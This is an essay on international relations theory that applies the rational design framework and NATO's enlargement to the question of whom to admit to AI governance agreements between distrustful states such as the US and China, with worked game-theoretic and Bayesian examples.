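# Restrictive Membership in AI Agreements When States' Intentions Are Uncertain

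## What the conjecture says and why it matters for AI

An international agreement has restrictive membership if it admits only states that meet a demanding condition, and inclusive membership if any state, or nearly any, may join. The Group of Seven is restrictive, since only rich countries belong to it, and the United Nations is inclusive. Governments that want to cooperate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose between the two each time they draft an AI arrangement, which here means any explicit agreement, organization, network or standing dialogue among states about AI. A well-known conjecture in international relations is that states choose narrower membership when they doubt one another's motives and when cheating is tempting.

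Deciding whom to admit is hardest when a candidate is a rival. Suppose several governments are drafting an agreement to limit how powerful an AI system any member may train, and a state they distrust might join. They do not know that state's AI intentions, meaning what it wants from advanced AI and whether it would keep an agreement that limits it. If they admit it and it cheats, the other members will have held back for nothing and may have fallen behind. If they exclude it, its developers can continue without any limit. Exclusion does the most harm when the state is a leading AI state, one whose developers work at or near the frontier of the technology. The United States and China are the main examples.

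In 2026 the US government tried both excluding China and talking to it. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that in August the State Department had a draft letter warning dozens of countries that they would lose their place in a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's AI framework. Six weeks later the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agreement also included a communication channel for AI-related incidents. In November the United States and nine other participants in the Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. The Chinese state newspaper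 Science and Technology Daily objected to the declaration in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

### The rational design framework

The conjecture comes from rational design, a theory that states deliberately shape institutions to fit the cooperation problem they face. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) set it out in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. Eight further articles applied it to cases ranging from NATO's enlargement to treaties on prisoners of war.

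They define an international institution as an explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate and that requires, forbids or permits certain behavior. The definition covers treaties and formal bodies such as the World Health Organization, as well as rules with no bureaucracy, such as diplomatic immunity. It excludes tacit bargains, so if two states each slow their AI development in the hope that the other will do the same, but never negotiate about it, they have not created an institution.

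Institutions differ in many ways, of which the theory covers five:

- membership: who belongs;
- scope: which issues the institution covers;
- centralization: whether a single body carries out important tasks, such as collecting information or enforcing rules;
- control: how members take collective decisions, and in particular how they vote;
- flexibility: how the rules adjust to new circumstances, for instance through escape clauses or renegotiation.

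The theory traces differences in these features to the problems states are trying to solve. One is the enforcement problem, the strength of each member's incentive to cheat on an agreement. Koremenos and colleagues measure it by the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can last, where the discount factor is the weight (between 0 and 1) that a state gives to the next period's benefits relative to today's. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year when both hold back and 1 when both cheat, while a state that cheats alone gains 5 that year. If a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good, holding back is worthwhile only for a state whose discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the reward for cheating alone rises from 5 to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. The threshold depends on the issue, not on how much a given government cares about the future.

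A distribution problem arises when several cooperative deals are possible and states prefer different ones. The number of states with a stake in the issue and the differences in their capabilities also matter. The last factor is uncertainty, which the theory divides into uncertainty about preferences (what another state wants), about behavior (what it is doing) and about the state of the world (what consequences actions will have, such as how dangerous an AI system is).

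### The three membership conjectures

Three of the theory's sixteen conjectures concern membership. In the original wording, they are:

- M1, on the temptation to cheat: "Restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem."
- M2, on not knowing what other states want: "Restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences."
- M3, on the division of gains: "Inclusive membership increases with the severity of the distribution problem."

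One reason for M1 is that collective action gets harder as a group grows. Another is that a restricted group can offer a club good, a benefit that members can keep from non-members, which gives states a reason to meet the conditions for joining.

M2 rests on the idea that joining can reveal what a state wants. Cooperative states prefer mutual restraint, whereas exploitative states prefer to cheat while others hold back. Screening means setting an entry condition that cooperative states will meet and exploitative ones will not. Meeting it is a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's type because the other type would find it too burdensome.

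M3 is based on the worry that a partner will gain more than oneself, which weakens as the group grows. Suppose a state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of the other members. In a group of two, a deal that gives each side a gain of 1 is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to each, so neither has a reason to sign. If the two states make the same deal inside a group of ten, it is worth 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, to each, because the other eight members gain nothing. A larger group also allows more trades, so a state that does badly against one partner can do well against another. This is one attraction of multilateral trade agreements.

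M1 and M2 both lead to a smaller group, but they rest on different assumptions about the states involved. As Koremenos and colleagues note, arguments about public goods assume that all the states share the same goals, while arguments about screening assume that some do not. Under M1, a large group is a problem because even well-meaning states are tempted to let others carry the burden. Under M2, the problem is which states join, so a large group would do no harm if every member had met a condition that exploitative states would refuse. A government that cites "trust" as its reason for keeping an AI group small may have either argument in mind, and the two arguments call for different rules.

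Koremenos and colleagues call these statements conjectures because they generalize from a common body of rational-choice theory without formally deriving them, though close variants of each have formal proofs elsewhere. Each conjecture describes what happens when one problem gets worse and everything else stays the same. Koremenos and colleagues also assume that states act purposefully, dislike risk, find institutions costly to set up and run, and value future gains enough for cooperation to be possible. That last assumption may be the weakest for AI. The theory excludes crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones, and a government convinced that a decisive lead in AI was a year away would be in something close to such a crisis.

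M1, M2 and M3 are predictions about what rational states will do, not advice about what states should do. Koremenos and colleagues think the approach can also support policy prescriptions, but they acknowledge that many attempts at institutional design fail because states misread their circumstances or make mistakes. Evidence that distrustful states restrict membership would therefore not settle whether restricting it is wise.

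### Number and membership

The number of states involved in an issue, which the theory calls "number", is distinct from the number that an agreement admits. It includes every state whose actions affect others or that is affected by others' actions. The issue determines this number, while the agreement's designers choose its membership. For example, sulfur from factories in the American Midwest falls as acid rain on New England and eastern Canada, so two countries are involved. Greenhouse gases from the same chimneys involve far more.

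A group of allies can refuse to admit China to an AI agreement, but Chinese developers will go on building AI systems that affect the allies, so the refusal changes the membership but not the number. Koremenos and colleagues make the same point about an imaginary treaty on cloned human organs, where one practical reason to be inclusive is that "excluded states might evade or undermine the rules". Number also includes how unevenly capabilities are spread. Nearly every state has some interest in how AI develops, as in the world economy, but few can set its course. A treaty with 150 members and neither leading AI state would have a broad membership but miss most of the development it was meant to govern.

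Membership decisions can, over time, determine the number of actors with a say in an issue. Because of earlier choices about whom to admit, only members have a voice when the European Union takes up a monetary question, however much the outcome affects outsiders. An AI group that excludes a rival state at its founding could likewise become the forum where later rules are made, leaving the rival with no standing in negotiations that concern it.

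### Why AI is a hard case

AI meets both the conditions for restriction and the condition for inclusion. The leading states are few and distrust each other, and the divide between the US and China widened over the summer of 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). A state may also benefit from cheating, since it could gain a commercial or military lead by continuing to train more powerful systems while others stopped. Under both M1 and M2, these conditions favor a restricted group.

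The states also disagree about how to divide the gains. A limit set at today's level of capability would preserve the leader's advantage, while one that let the follower catch up would end it. Both states might prefer either limit to an unrestrained race, but they would rank the two limits in opposite order. This is a distribution problem, which under M3 calls for more members. Koremenos and colleagues recognize that when an issue has both an enforcement and a distribution problem, membership rules cannot remedy both. They suggest using a separate tool for each problem, for instance restricting membership to deal with cheating and widening the agreement's scope to deal with the division of gains. In an AI agreement, a small group might combine limits on training with shared access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, so that a member that gave up more on one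 issue received more on the other.

The weight M3 deserves here depends on whom the leading states compare themselves with. In the example above, the deal gained value in a larger group because each state measured itself against the average member. If the United States and China measure themselves only against each other, the deal is worth 0 to both, and adding members such as Brazil or Kenya doesn't change that. The opportunities for trade-offs would remain, but the main argument for M3 would lose most of its force.

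It also depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. Koremenos and colleagues observe that when a first strike can paralyze an opponent, enforcing an arms control agreement matters far more than any dispute over arms levels. If a hidden lead in AI could have a similar effect, M1 and M2 would outweigh M3. If a state that cheated would gain only a few months of commercial advantage, dividing the benefits would be the larger obstacle. Governments do not know which is true and may disagree about it.

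### Criticism of the framework

The main criticism of rational design is Duffield's *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (2003), published two years after the special issue. Duffield accepted the project's rationalist premises and assessed it on its own terms.

He considered the project's definition of an institution too narrow. The definition leaves out tacit bargains, and the project also neglects arrangements that powerful states impose on weaker ones. The draft letter of August 2026 shows why this matters for AI. If smaller countries join a coalition because a leading AI state has made them choose, the coalition's membership reflects that state's leverage at least as much as a joint solution to a common problem. The published reply, *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), says the project deliberately limited the definition to explicit and observable arrangements.

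Duffield's more serious objection is that the framework has no explicit place for interests, power, existing institutions or ideas, even though these cause enforcement and distribution problems. In AI, for example, a government that expects slow progress will see less to gain from cheating than one that expects a breakthrough next year, so the severity of the enforcement problem depends partly on what governments believe about AI progress.

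The two sides disagree directly about power. In *Rational Design*, the article that closes the special issue, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) concede that power needs fuller treatment. But they doubt that leaving it out distorts their results, because they see no reason to expect it to correlate with the cooperation problems in their theory. Duffield replies that power affects both how much states worry about relative gains and how much they lose when a partner cheats. He seems to be right in the case of AI. A state with no frontier developers gives up little by promising not to train the most powerful systems, while a leading state could lose its position if it keeps that promise and others cheat.

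Measurement is another weakness. The conjectures are about what happens as problems grow more severe, but the framework doesn't explain how to tell high uncertainty from low, and most of the case studies record only that a problem was present. Almost any two states are somewhat uncertain about each other's preferences, so nearly every restrictive group could count as support for M2.

The evidence from the special issue is thin too. Koremenos and colleagues report that nearly 70 percent of their findings were strongly positive, but Duffield points out that nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two case studies or fewer. The membership conjectures had the weakest support. The cases contradicted M1, and Duffield disputes the support claimed for M2 and finds the support for M3 little better. One of the three studies behind M3, on nineteenth-century trade, mentioned it in passing and did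 not formally test it. Another attributed inclusive membership in postwar aviation to disputes over gains, but states largely regulated that market through exclusive bilateral agreements. The third, on prisoners of war, found only weak support, and for a different reason from the original one. In that case, wide membership helped because joining signaled that a state accepted common rules.

Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They have no single model from which all the conjectures follow, and no general account of domestic politics. They also cannot say when states will solve a problem through membership rather than some other feature. By their own conjectures, a distribution problem could equally lead to wider scope or greater flexibility. Duffield counts sixteen links between problems and design features out of a possible thirty-five. No conjecture links uncertainty about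 behavior, or about the state of the world, to membership. Koremenos and colleagues left out the second link deliberately, because they hold that membership rules may reduce uncertainty about what other states want but cannot reduce uncertainty about the state of the world.

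## Uncertainty about what states want and uncertainty about what AI will do

An entry condition can reveal to existing members only what a candidate already knows. A state knows whether it intends to keep an agreement, so its willingness to meet a demanding condition gives the others information about its intentions. No state knows whether developers could keep control of an AI system far more capable than today's. If five governments set a demanding condition and all meet it, they learn something about one another's intentions, but they still don't know whether such a system could be controlled.

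Developers have private evidence from testing their own systems, and a group that admits their government may see that evidence. The members would learn from the test results the government shares, but it could share them without joining, or join and keep them secret. A demanding membership condition may also slow research into how AI will behave, since it can keep out a country whose laboratories have useful results.

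### Three kinds of uncertainty and their remedies

Game theorists often group uncertainty about preferences and uncertainty about the state of the world together as "incomplete information". Koremenos and colleagues distinguish them, and add uncertainty about behavior, because states design institutions differently to cope with each.

| What a government does not know | The question in an AI agreement | Remedy in the theory |
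|---|---|---|
| Preferences: what another state wants | Would it keep a limit on training if it could gain by cheating? | Restrictive membership |
| Behavior: what another state is doing | Is it secretly training a system above the limit? | Central monitoring |
| State of the world: what consequences actions will have | Could developers lose control of a system above the limit? | Pooled research and flexible rules |

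Koremenos and colleagues illustrate central monitoring with the medieval law merchant, a system in which an official kept records of traders' conduct and shared them with prospective partners. The official also settled disputes and awarded damages. A monitoring body can help states interpret a violation as well as detect it. If a developer exceeded a training limit by mistake, the body could tell other members so before they retaliated.

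Monitoring can also reveal something about a state's motives. Koremenos and colleagues point out that a state's consent to inspection by an organization such as the International Atomic Energy Agency is informative even before the inspectors find anything. Similarly, a government that refused all inspection of its data centers would raise doubts about its intentions, although it might only be protecting commercial or military secrets.

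When states are uncertain about the technology itself, they can share the cost of research, as they do in Antarctica. But each state may have reasons to withhold or distort its results. Flexible rules also help by letting states sign before they know how an agreement will turn out and renegotiate once they have some experience with it. A veto over new rules offers similar protection.

Planned renegotiation works less well when states cannot separate an agreement's effects from other influences. This would be a serious problem in AI. If one country's developers pulled ahead two years after signing, the cause might be the terms of the agreement, a better algorithm or a larger supply of chips. Planned renegotiation also does not show whether a member is cheating.

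The main kind of uncertainty varies from issue to issue. Late in the Cold War, the superpowers knew a good deal about each other's forces but were unsure of each other's aims. In environmental negotiations, most of the uncertainty is scientific. Governments negotiating about AI face all three kinds at once, and they often have to infer a rival's aims from behavior that also depends on what the rival believes about the technology.

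### What US and Chinese statements and acts reveal

In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and three days later the Chinese government published one on global AI governance. The two governments' intentions are harder to infer from their statements and actions since then than from these titles, which suggest that the United States wanted to dominate and China wanted to cooperate.

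On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, President Trump gave reporters in Ireland several reasons for not doing so. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he wanted to keep the US lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", which is a motive. He also said that critics were raising "things that won't happen", which is a belief about AI risk. And he argued that winning would help to address the risks, a belief that could lead even a worried government to race. Any of the three could explain the US position, so the position does not show which matters most.

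President Xi has spoken mainly about AI's risks. In July 2026 he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A government that feared AI would say this, but so would one that wanted to slow a competitor, and either could say it without giving up much. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes noted.

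The US government's reasons for opposing global rules are also unclear. After the US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration may want to protect the US lead, think the danger is small, or accept that the danger is real but distrust international bodies to manage it. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation but said that AI had harmful elements that required careful management.

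An act can be better evidence of a state's intentions than a statement because it requires a sacrifice. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China still had big disputes over AI chips and export controls. US limits on chip sales cost American companies revenue. But a government bent on dominance would accept that loss, and so would one that only wanted to keep a dangerous technology from a state it distrusted, so observers can't tell from the limits which motive is behind them.

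The dialogue comes closest to the remedy for uncertainty about the technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This suggests that neither government thinks the danger is zero, but it doesn't show how much weight either gives it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". A government worried about the risks could use that phrase, and so could one interested only in the benefits.

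None of these statements and acts reveals hidden conduct. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up could reveal some, but Stan noted that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. Each government would also decide what to report. If China or the United States reported nothing for a year, it might have had no incidents, judged that none qualified, or concealed one. Distinguishing these cases would require monitoring, which neither government has announced.

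### Why racing does not reveal a motive

Suppose a rival state's developers are training more powerful AI systems as fast as they can, with their government's support. The government may be a dominance-seeker, an exploitative state that wants a decisive lead and would break an agreement to get one. Or it may be a skeptic, a cooperative state that would accept mutual restraint if it thought the danger from AI was large, but thinks it is small.

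The numbers that follow are illustrative. An observer begins by thinking the two motives equally likely, and expects either type of government to race with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the probability of the dominance motive once the observer sees the state race:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The observer has learned nothing, because both types were equally likely to race. Now suppose that evidence of serious danger appears and both governments see it. The observer expects a dominance-seeker to continue with probability 0.8 and a skeptic with probability 0.2. If the state continues, the probability of the dominance motive becomes:

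(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the state stops, the probability falls to 0.2. Some doubt remains either way. A dominance-seeker might stop because a system nobody can control would be useless to it, and a skeptic might continue because it wanted more evidence.

This inference works only if the rival believes the evidence. Chinese officials might suspect that a warning from American companies was a ploy to slow China down, and American officials might suspect that a Chinese warning was a ploy to slow the United States down. If a skeptic that distrusted the source would continue with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, seeing the rival continue would raise the probability of the dominance motive only to about 0.57. Trump attributed the warnings of September 2026 to unnamed "negative forces", so his refusal to slow down then does little to show how he would respond to evidence he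 accepted.

Koremenos and colleagues describe a trade dispute with a similar structure. European governments restricted imports of American beef from hormone-treated cattle, and other governments could not be sure whether the aim was to protect consumers' health or farmers' profits. A World Trade Organization panel ruled that the hormones posed no threat to health. The European Union kept its restrictions, which suggested that the aim was to protect farmers' profits, but only to the extent that Europeans trusted the panel's science. Labeling the beef would have let shoppers decide for themselves, but there were doubts about whether anyone could monitor the labels.

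A state may also race out of fear. Koremenos and colleagues ask whether India tested nuclear weapons to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China, and the same question arises about AI. A fearful government would prefer mutual restraint but will not stop alone. Suppose an observer initially considers dominance, skepticism and fear equally likely motives, and expects a fearful state to continue with probability 0.8 because its rival has not stopped. If the state continues, the probability of skepticism falls from 0.33 to 0.11, while dominance and fear each rise to 0.44. Skepticism now looks unlikely, but the observer still does not know whether the state would keep an agreement. An offer of mutual limits with reliable monitoring would be a better test, since a fearful state would have reason to accept it and a state seeking dominance would not.

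### The cost of misreading a rival

If a group mistakes a skeptic for a dominance-seeker, it will exclude a state that only needed evidence. Exclusion may then cut that state off from the shared research that could have changed its mind. The state will keep racing, and the members will probably take this as proof that they were right to exclude it.

The opposite error is to offer evidence of danger to a government that won't cooperate because it wants dominance. Such a government may already agree that the technology is dangerous and want to develop it first for that reason. Further research will not change its policy, and talks about the research may give it more time to develop the technology. It may also learn something useful from the research, because a test that shows how an AI system could cause harm often shows what the system can do.

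How confident a group should be before it excludes a state depends on which error would do more harm. If the probability that a state seeks dominance is 0.8, exclusion is better only if wrongly excluding a skeptic would do less than four times as much harm as wrongly courting a dominance-seeker, since 0.8 is four times 0.2. That condition is easily met for a state with no frontier developers, because it matters little whether such a state joins. But wrongly excluding a leading AI state could well do more than four times as much harm as wrongly courting it.

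A group can reduce both risks by sharing evidence of danger before it decides on membership, as long as the evidence does not help anyone build the dangerous system. In the two-motive example, members see how the rival responds and revise the probability of the dominance motive from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. They can then choose their rules with more confidence. Regular contact with a rival may provide similar information.

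### When leaders do not yet know what they want

The reasoning so far assumes that a rival has a settled motive for others to discover. Koremenos and colleagues explicitly assume that states know their own preferences and are uncertain only about those of others. This assumption is doubtful for AI because leaders do not yet know what the technology will make possible. A government that has never thought a decisive military advantage was within reach may have no firm view on whether it would take one.

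One reply is that a state's basic aims, such as security and prosperity, are fairly stable, and only its policies shift as it learns more about AI. On this view, unsettled preferences are uncertainty about the world, which research would resolve. This is true in some cases, such as when a government that opposed limits because it thought AI was harmless might accept them after a serious accident without changing its aims.

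But a state whose aims stay the same may still stop cooperating. In the earlier example, a bigger reward for cheating raised the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.75. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore keep the agreement at first and break it once AI had made cheating more profitable. It could have joined in good faith, and a test of its intentions at entry would have been accurate at the time.

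Statements by US officials in 2026 suggest that their position was still changing. In September Trump spoke of dangers that would not happen, but by November he spoke of harmful elements that needed careful management. He may have changed his mind or chosen softer words for a summit in China. Bessent said in November that the need to manage new areas of risk would grow as the technology advanced. Officials and companies within one country may also want different things, so a country may have no single motive.

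If preferences are unsettled, a state that meets a demanding condition in 2027 has shown only what it wants given what it expects of AI at that time. The other members would need to test its intentions again as the technology changed, and to write the agreement so that they could adjust its limits if the temptation to cheat grew. The discussions that help leaders form a view of AI may also shape what they want, and an excluded government would form its view without taking part in those discussions.

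## How an entry price separates cooperative states from exploitative ones

M2, the conjecture that doubts about motives lead to narrower membership, rests on the assumption that an entry condition can reveal whether a candidate state is cooperative or exploitative. Whether a condition reveals this depends on how much each type of state would gain from joining and how heavily the condition would burden it.

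Members want to know a candidate's type because even a cooperative state will cheat if it expects others to cheat. A trust game shows why. Two states each choose once whether to hold back or cheat. Each gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the state that holds back gains 0, while the cheater gains 5 if it is exploitative but only 2 if it is cooperative. An exploitative state therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does. A cooperative state does better by matching the other's choice, so its decision depends on p, the probability that the other state is cooperative. If it expects a cooperative partner to hold back, it gains 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by cheating, so holding back is better only if p is above 0.5.

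Two cooperative states that each put p at 0.4 will both cheat, and each will gain 1 instead of 3. If both had first met a condition that no exploitative state would meet, p would rise to 1 and they could cooperate.

### The signaling model

Entry to a group can be modeled in four steps:

1. The candidate knows its own type. The members do not, but they start with some estimate of the probability that it is cooperative.
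2. The members announce an entry condition.
3. The candidate applies if membership is worth more to it than the condition costs, and otherwise stays out.
4. The members see what the candidate did and revise their estimate.

The outcome is separating if only cooperative states apply, because members can then tell a candidate's type from whether it applies. It is pooling if cooperative and exploitative states both apply or both stay out, which leaves the members' estimate of the candidate's type unchanged.

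The simplest condition is a flat price, which costs both types the same. A fee to help pay for a shared testing center would be one. A cooperative state applies if the price is below its benefit from joining, and an exploitative state stays out if the price is above its own benefit. A flat price therefore separates them only if:

exploitative state's benefit < price < cooperative state's benefit

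If a cooperative state would gain 10 from joining and an exploitative state would gain 7, only the cooperative state would apply at a price of 8. At a price of 5 both would apply, and at 11 neither would.

No flat price can keep out only the exploitative state if that state would gain at least as much as the cooperative one. This could easily happen in AI. Suppose the group gives its members access to advanced chips, and an exploitative state could use them in a secret program as well as for ordinary purposes. If that raised its benefit from 7 to 12, a price of 11 would keep out the cooperative state and let in the exploitative one, which is worse than having no price.

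In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that spending money to prove good intentions would not work if AI could bring lasting dominance. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm until it had that dominance, so it would pay any amount that a restrained state would.

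The members need a condition that burdens an exploitative state more than a cooperative one. Suppose they require every member to open its data centers to inspection. A cooperative state gains 10 from joining and loses 4 in staff time and confidentiality, so it comes out 6 ahead and applies. An exploitative state gains 7 but loses 9, because inspection would end its secret program, so it stays out. The flat price of 8 would also have kept the exploitative state out, but would have left the cooperative state only 2 ahead. If access to chips raised the exploitative state's benefit to 12, it would apply despite the inspections. The members would then have to make the inspections more burdensome for it or stop offering the chips.

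The exploitative state's cost is 9 only if inspectors are certain to find its secret program. Suppose they find it with probability q. The state pays the same 4 as everyone else and loses a further 5 only if the program is found, so its expected cost is 4 + 5q. This exceeds its benefit of 7 only if q is above 0.6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. If that spending brought q down to 0.5, the exploitative state would apply, and the members might take its application as proof of good intentions.

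Members can also misjudge a state that stays out, since it may only be protecting secrets. Suppose members think a state is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative, and expect a cooperative state to apply with probability 0.6 and an exploitative one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a state that applies is cooperative with probability 0.86. A state that stays out is still cooperative with probability 0.31, so members who treat every refusal as hostile would be wrong almost a third of the time.

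### Kydd's study of NATO enlargement

*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001), one of the eight case studies in the original special issue, applied this reasoning to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO published its membership criteria in September 1995, invited the three countries to begin talks in July 1997 and admitted them in March 1999, according to *Evaluating NATO enlargement* (Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson, 2020).

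Candidates had to meet standards on democratization, civilian control of the military, and the settlement of border and ethnic disputes with their neighbors. Kydd argues that states more committed to cooperation would be willing to meet these criteria and less committed states would not. This is plausible for border disputes, for example, because a government that hopes to take some of its neighbor's territory must abandon that aim to settle the border, while a government without that aim gives up little. The requirement is therefore closer to the inspection in the example above than to a flat fee.

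According to Kydd, NATO's membership criteria also encouraged cooperative behavior among states that hoped to join. This benefit is separate from screening and can conflict with it. If a government settles a dispute only because it wants to join, its neighbors are safer, but NATO learns less about how that government will behave after it joins and the incentive is gone.

Kydd concludes that enlargement built trust among the East European states that gained membership but damaged trust between NATO and Russia. In 1993 President Boris Yeltsin warned President Bill Clinton that many Russians would see enlargement as a way of isolating their country, and in May 1995 he said he saw "nothing but humiliation for Russia" in it. Clinton assumed that Yeltsin mainly feared nationalists at home. As Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson recount, Clinton put off concrete steps toward enlargement until after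 Russia's 1996 election, and in 1997 NATO and Russia signed an agreement meant to show that enlargement would not divide Europe again. If Russian officials sincerely saw enlargement as a threat to their security or status, neither the delay nor the agreement could have removed that threat.

Trust can break down in this way even if neither side is hostile. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Kydd. Suppose Russia at first thought NATO was cooperative with probability 0.6. It expected a cooperative NATO to enlarge with probability 0.5 and an exploitative one with probability 0.9. After seeing NATO enlarge, Russia would put the probability that NATO was cooperative at:

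(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.45

In the trust game, a cooperative state holds back only if this probability is above 0.5. A cooperative Russia would therefore have held back before enlargement but not afterward.

Kydd calls this a dilemma because admitting more states widens the zone of peace and mutual trust, but the states left out may fear the larger group as a hostile alliance. Even a candidate that meets every criterion may therefore be a poor choice if admitting it would destroy more trust outside the group than it would build inside. The risk is greatest when the excluded state is the one whose cooperation matters most, as China would be for an AI group led by the United States.

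### Later assessments of enlargement

Later scholars disagree about how much enlargement damaged relations with Russia. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson, who introduce a collection of articles on the subject, think it contributed to the decline but was not the only cause. Among the contributors, Rajan Menon and William Ruger think enlargement was a disaster for the United States, partly because it antagonized Russia. Kimberly Marten considers it one of many Russian grievances, along with the wars in Kosovo and Iraq, and argues that it hurt Russia's sense of status more than its security. Andrey Sushentsov and William Wohlforth put more weight on NATO's central place in European security, which limited Russia's influence whether or not the alliance grew. Alexander Lanoszka argues that enlargement protected Eastern Europe from Russian attempts to rebuild an empire and did little harm.

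The timing also raises doubts about a simple link between enlargement and lost trust. According to an essay in the Journal of Democracy, President George W. Bush pushed for a second round in 2002, when the United States and Russia were cooperating closely against terrorism. Seven more countries joined in 2004. A sharp loss of trust in 1999 would be hard to reconcile with that cooperation, although governments that distrust each other can still work together against a common enemy.

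Writing in the same collection, Paul Poast and Alexandra Chinchilla compared when countries democratized with when they joined NATO. They found that the prospect of joining the European Union did more to drive democratic development, while NATO mainly affected civilian control of the military. This weakens the signal that Kydd describes. If a government was already reforming to join the European Union, NATO's democratic criteria required little more of it, so meeting them showed little about its commitment to NATO. Poast and Chinchilla also found that efforts to link democratization to NATO membership were inconsistent.

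Hungary and Poland, two of the three countries in Kydd's study, later moved away from democratic standards. Their original reforms may still have been sincere, since governments and their aims change. States were judged at entry, and meeting the criteria in the 1990s could not show what a different government would want twenty years later.

Russia's absence from NATO is not evidence of its type either. In another article in the collection, Timothy Andrews Sayle describes a widespread fear among Western policymakers that admitting Russia would cause trouble. In the signaling model, staying out is informative only if the state could have joined by meeting the entry price. A state that expects rejection whatever it does has no reason to meet it, even if it is cooperative. An AI group that ruled out China in advance would also learn nothing from China's absence.

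### The evidence for M2

Koremenos and colleagues report that two of the eight case studies, including Kydd's, strongly supported M2 and that no significant evidence contradicted it. They conclude that membership matters more as a source of information and reassurance than as a way to exclude cheats.

The two favorable cases are weak evidence for M2. Six of the eight studies produced no finding on it, so the absence of contrary evidence partly reflects a lack of tests. Koremenos and colleagues themselves warn about selection bias. Studying a case in which states were uncertain and restricted membership cannot show that the uncertainty was enough to cause the restriction without a comparison to cases in which states were just as uncertain but admitted almost anyone. NATO also had other possible reasons to be selective, such as the cost of defending each new member.

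*Screening Out Risk* (Donno, Metzger and Russett, 2015) used data on pairs of states and international organizations from 1951 to 2000 and found that states posing greater security risks were less likely to be members. Security organizations and highly institutionalized ones were especially selective. This is better evidence that organizations are selective than two case studies could provide, but it doesn't test M2 directly. An organization that keeps out a state with a record of conflict may be acting on what it knows about that state, whereas M2 concerns states whose aims are unclear.

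### Costs before entry and penalties for later breach

A cost that a state pays before it joins can reveal what it wants, but once the state has paid, the cost no longer gives it a reason to behave well. A penalty for breaking the agreement does give it such a reason. Patell and Guest distinguish four types of cost according to when a state pays and whether the payment depends on its later conduct. A brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the same four types and gives examples from AI:

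- Sunk costs: the state pays at the start, whatever it does later. CSET's examples include licensing requirements for AI algorithms and investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the state pays later, again whatever it does. Examples are sustained verification and accounting for the AI chips in data centers.
- Tying hands: the state pays later only if it breaks its word. A government that publicly commits to testing its AI models, for example, risks its reputation.
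- Reducible costs: the state pays at the start but can recover some of the cost through its later conduct. CSET mentions investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. Patell and Guest suggest assets held in escrow, which the state would forfeit if it broke its commitment.

Escrow shows how a penalty differs from a signal. Suppose an exploitative state that has joined would gain 12 by cheating, and every member has deposited 15, which it forfeits if the others catch it cheating. If the probability of detection is q, a cheater expects to lose 15q, so the deposit deters the state only if q is above 0.8. With detection that likely, the exploitative state might still join, but it would comply with the agreement. The other members would not learn its type, but they would have less need to know it. A signal, by contrast, protects members only if it identifies the state's type correctly,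 because nothing restrains an exploitative state once it is admitted.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that AI makes worse. In the power shift problem, a penalty that once deterred a state may stop deterring it after it acquires far more powerful AI. If the gain from cheating rose from 12 to 100, a deposit of 15 would no longer deter anyone, even if detection were certain. In the type shift problem, a state's intentions change because its leaders change or because dominance comes within reach. A large enough penalty can still work after such a change, since it deters either type of state, but a signal given at entry cannot.

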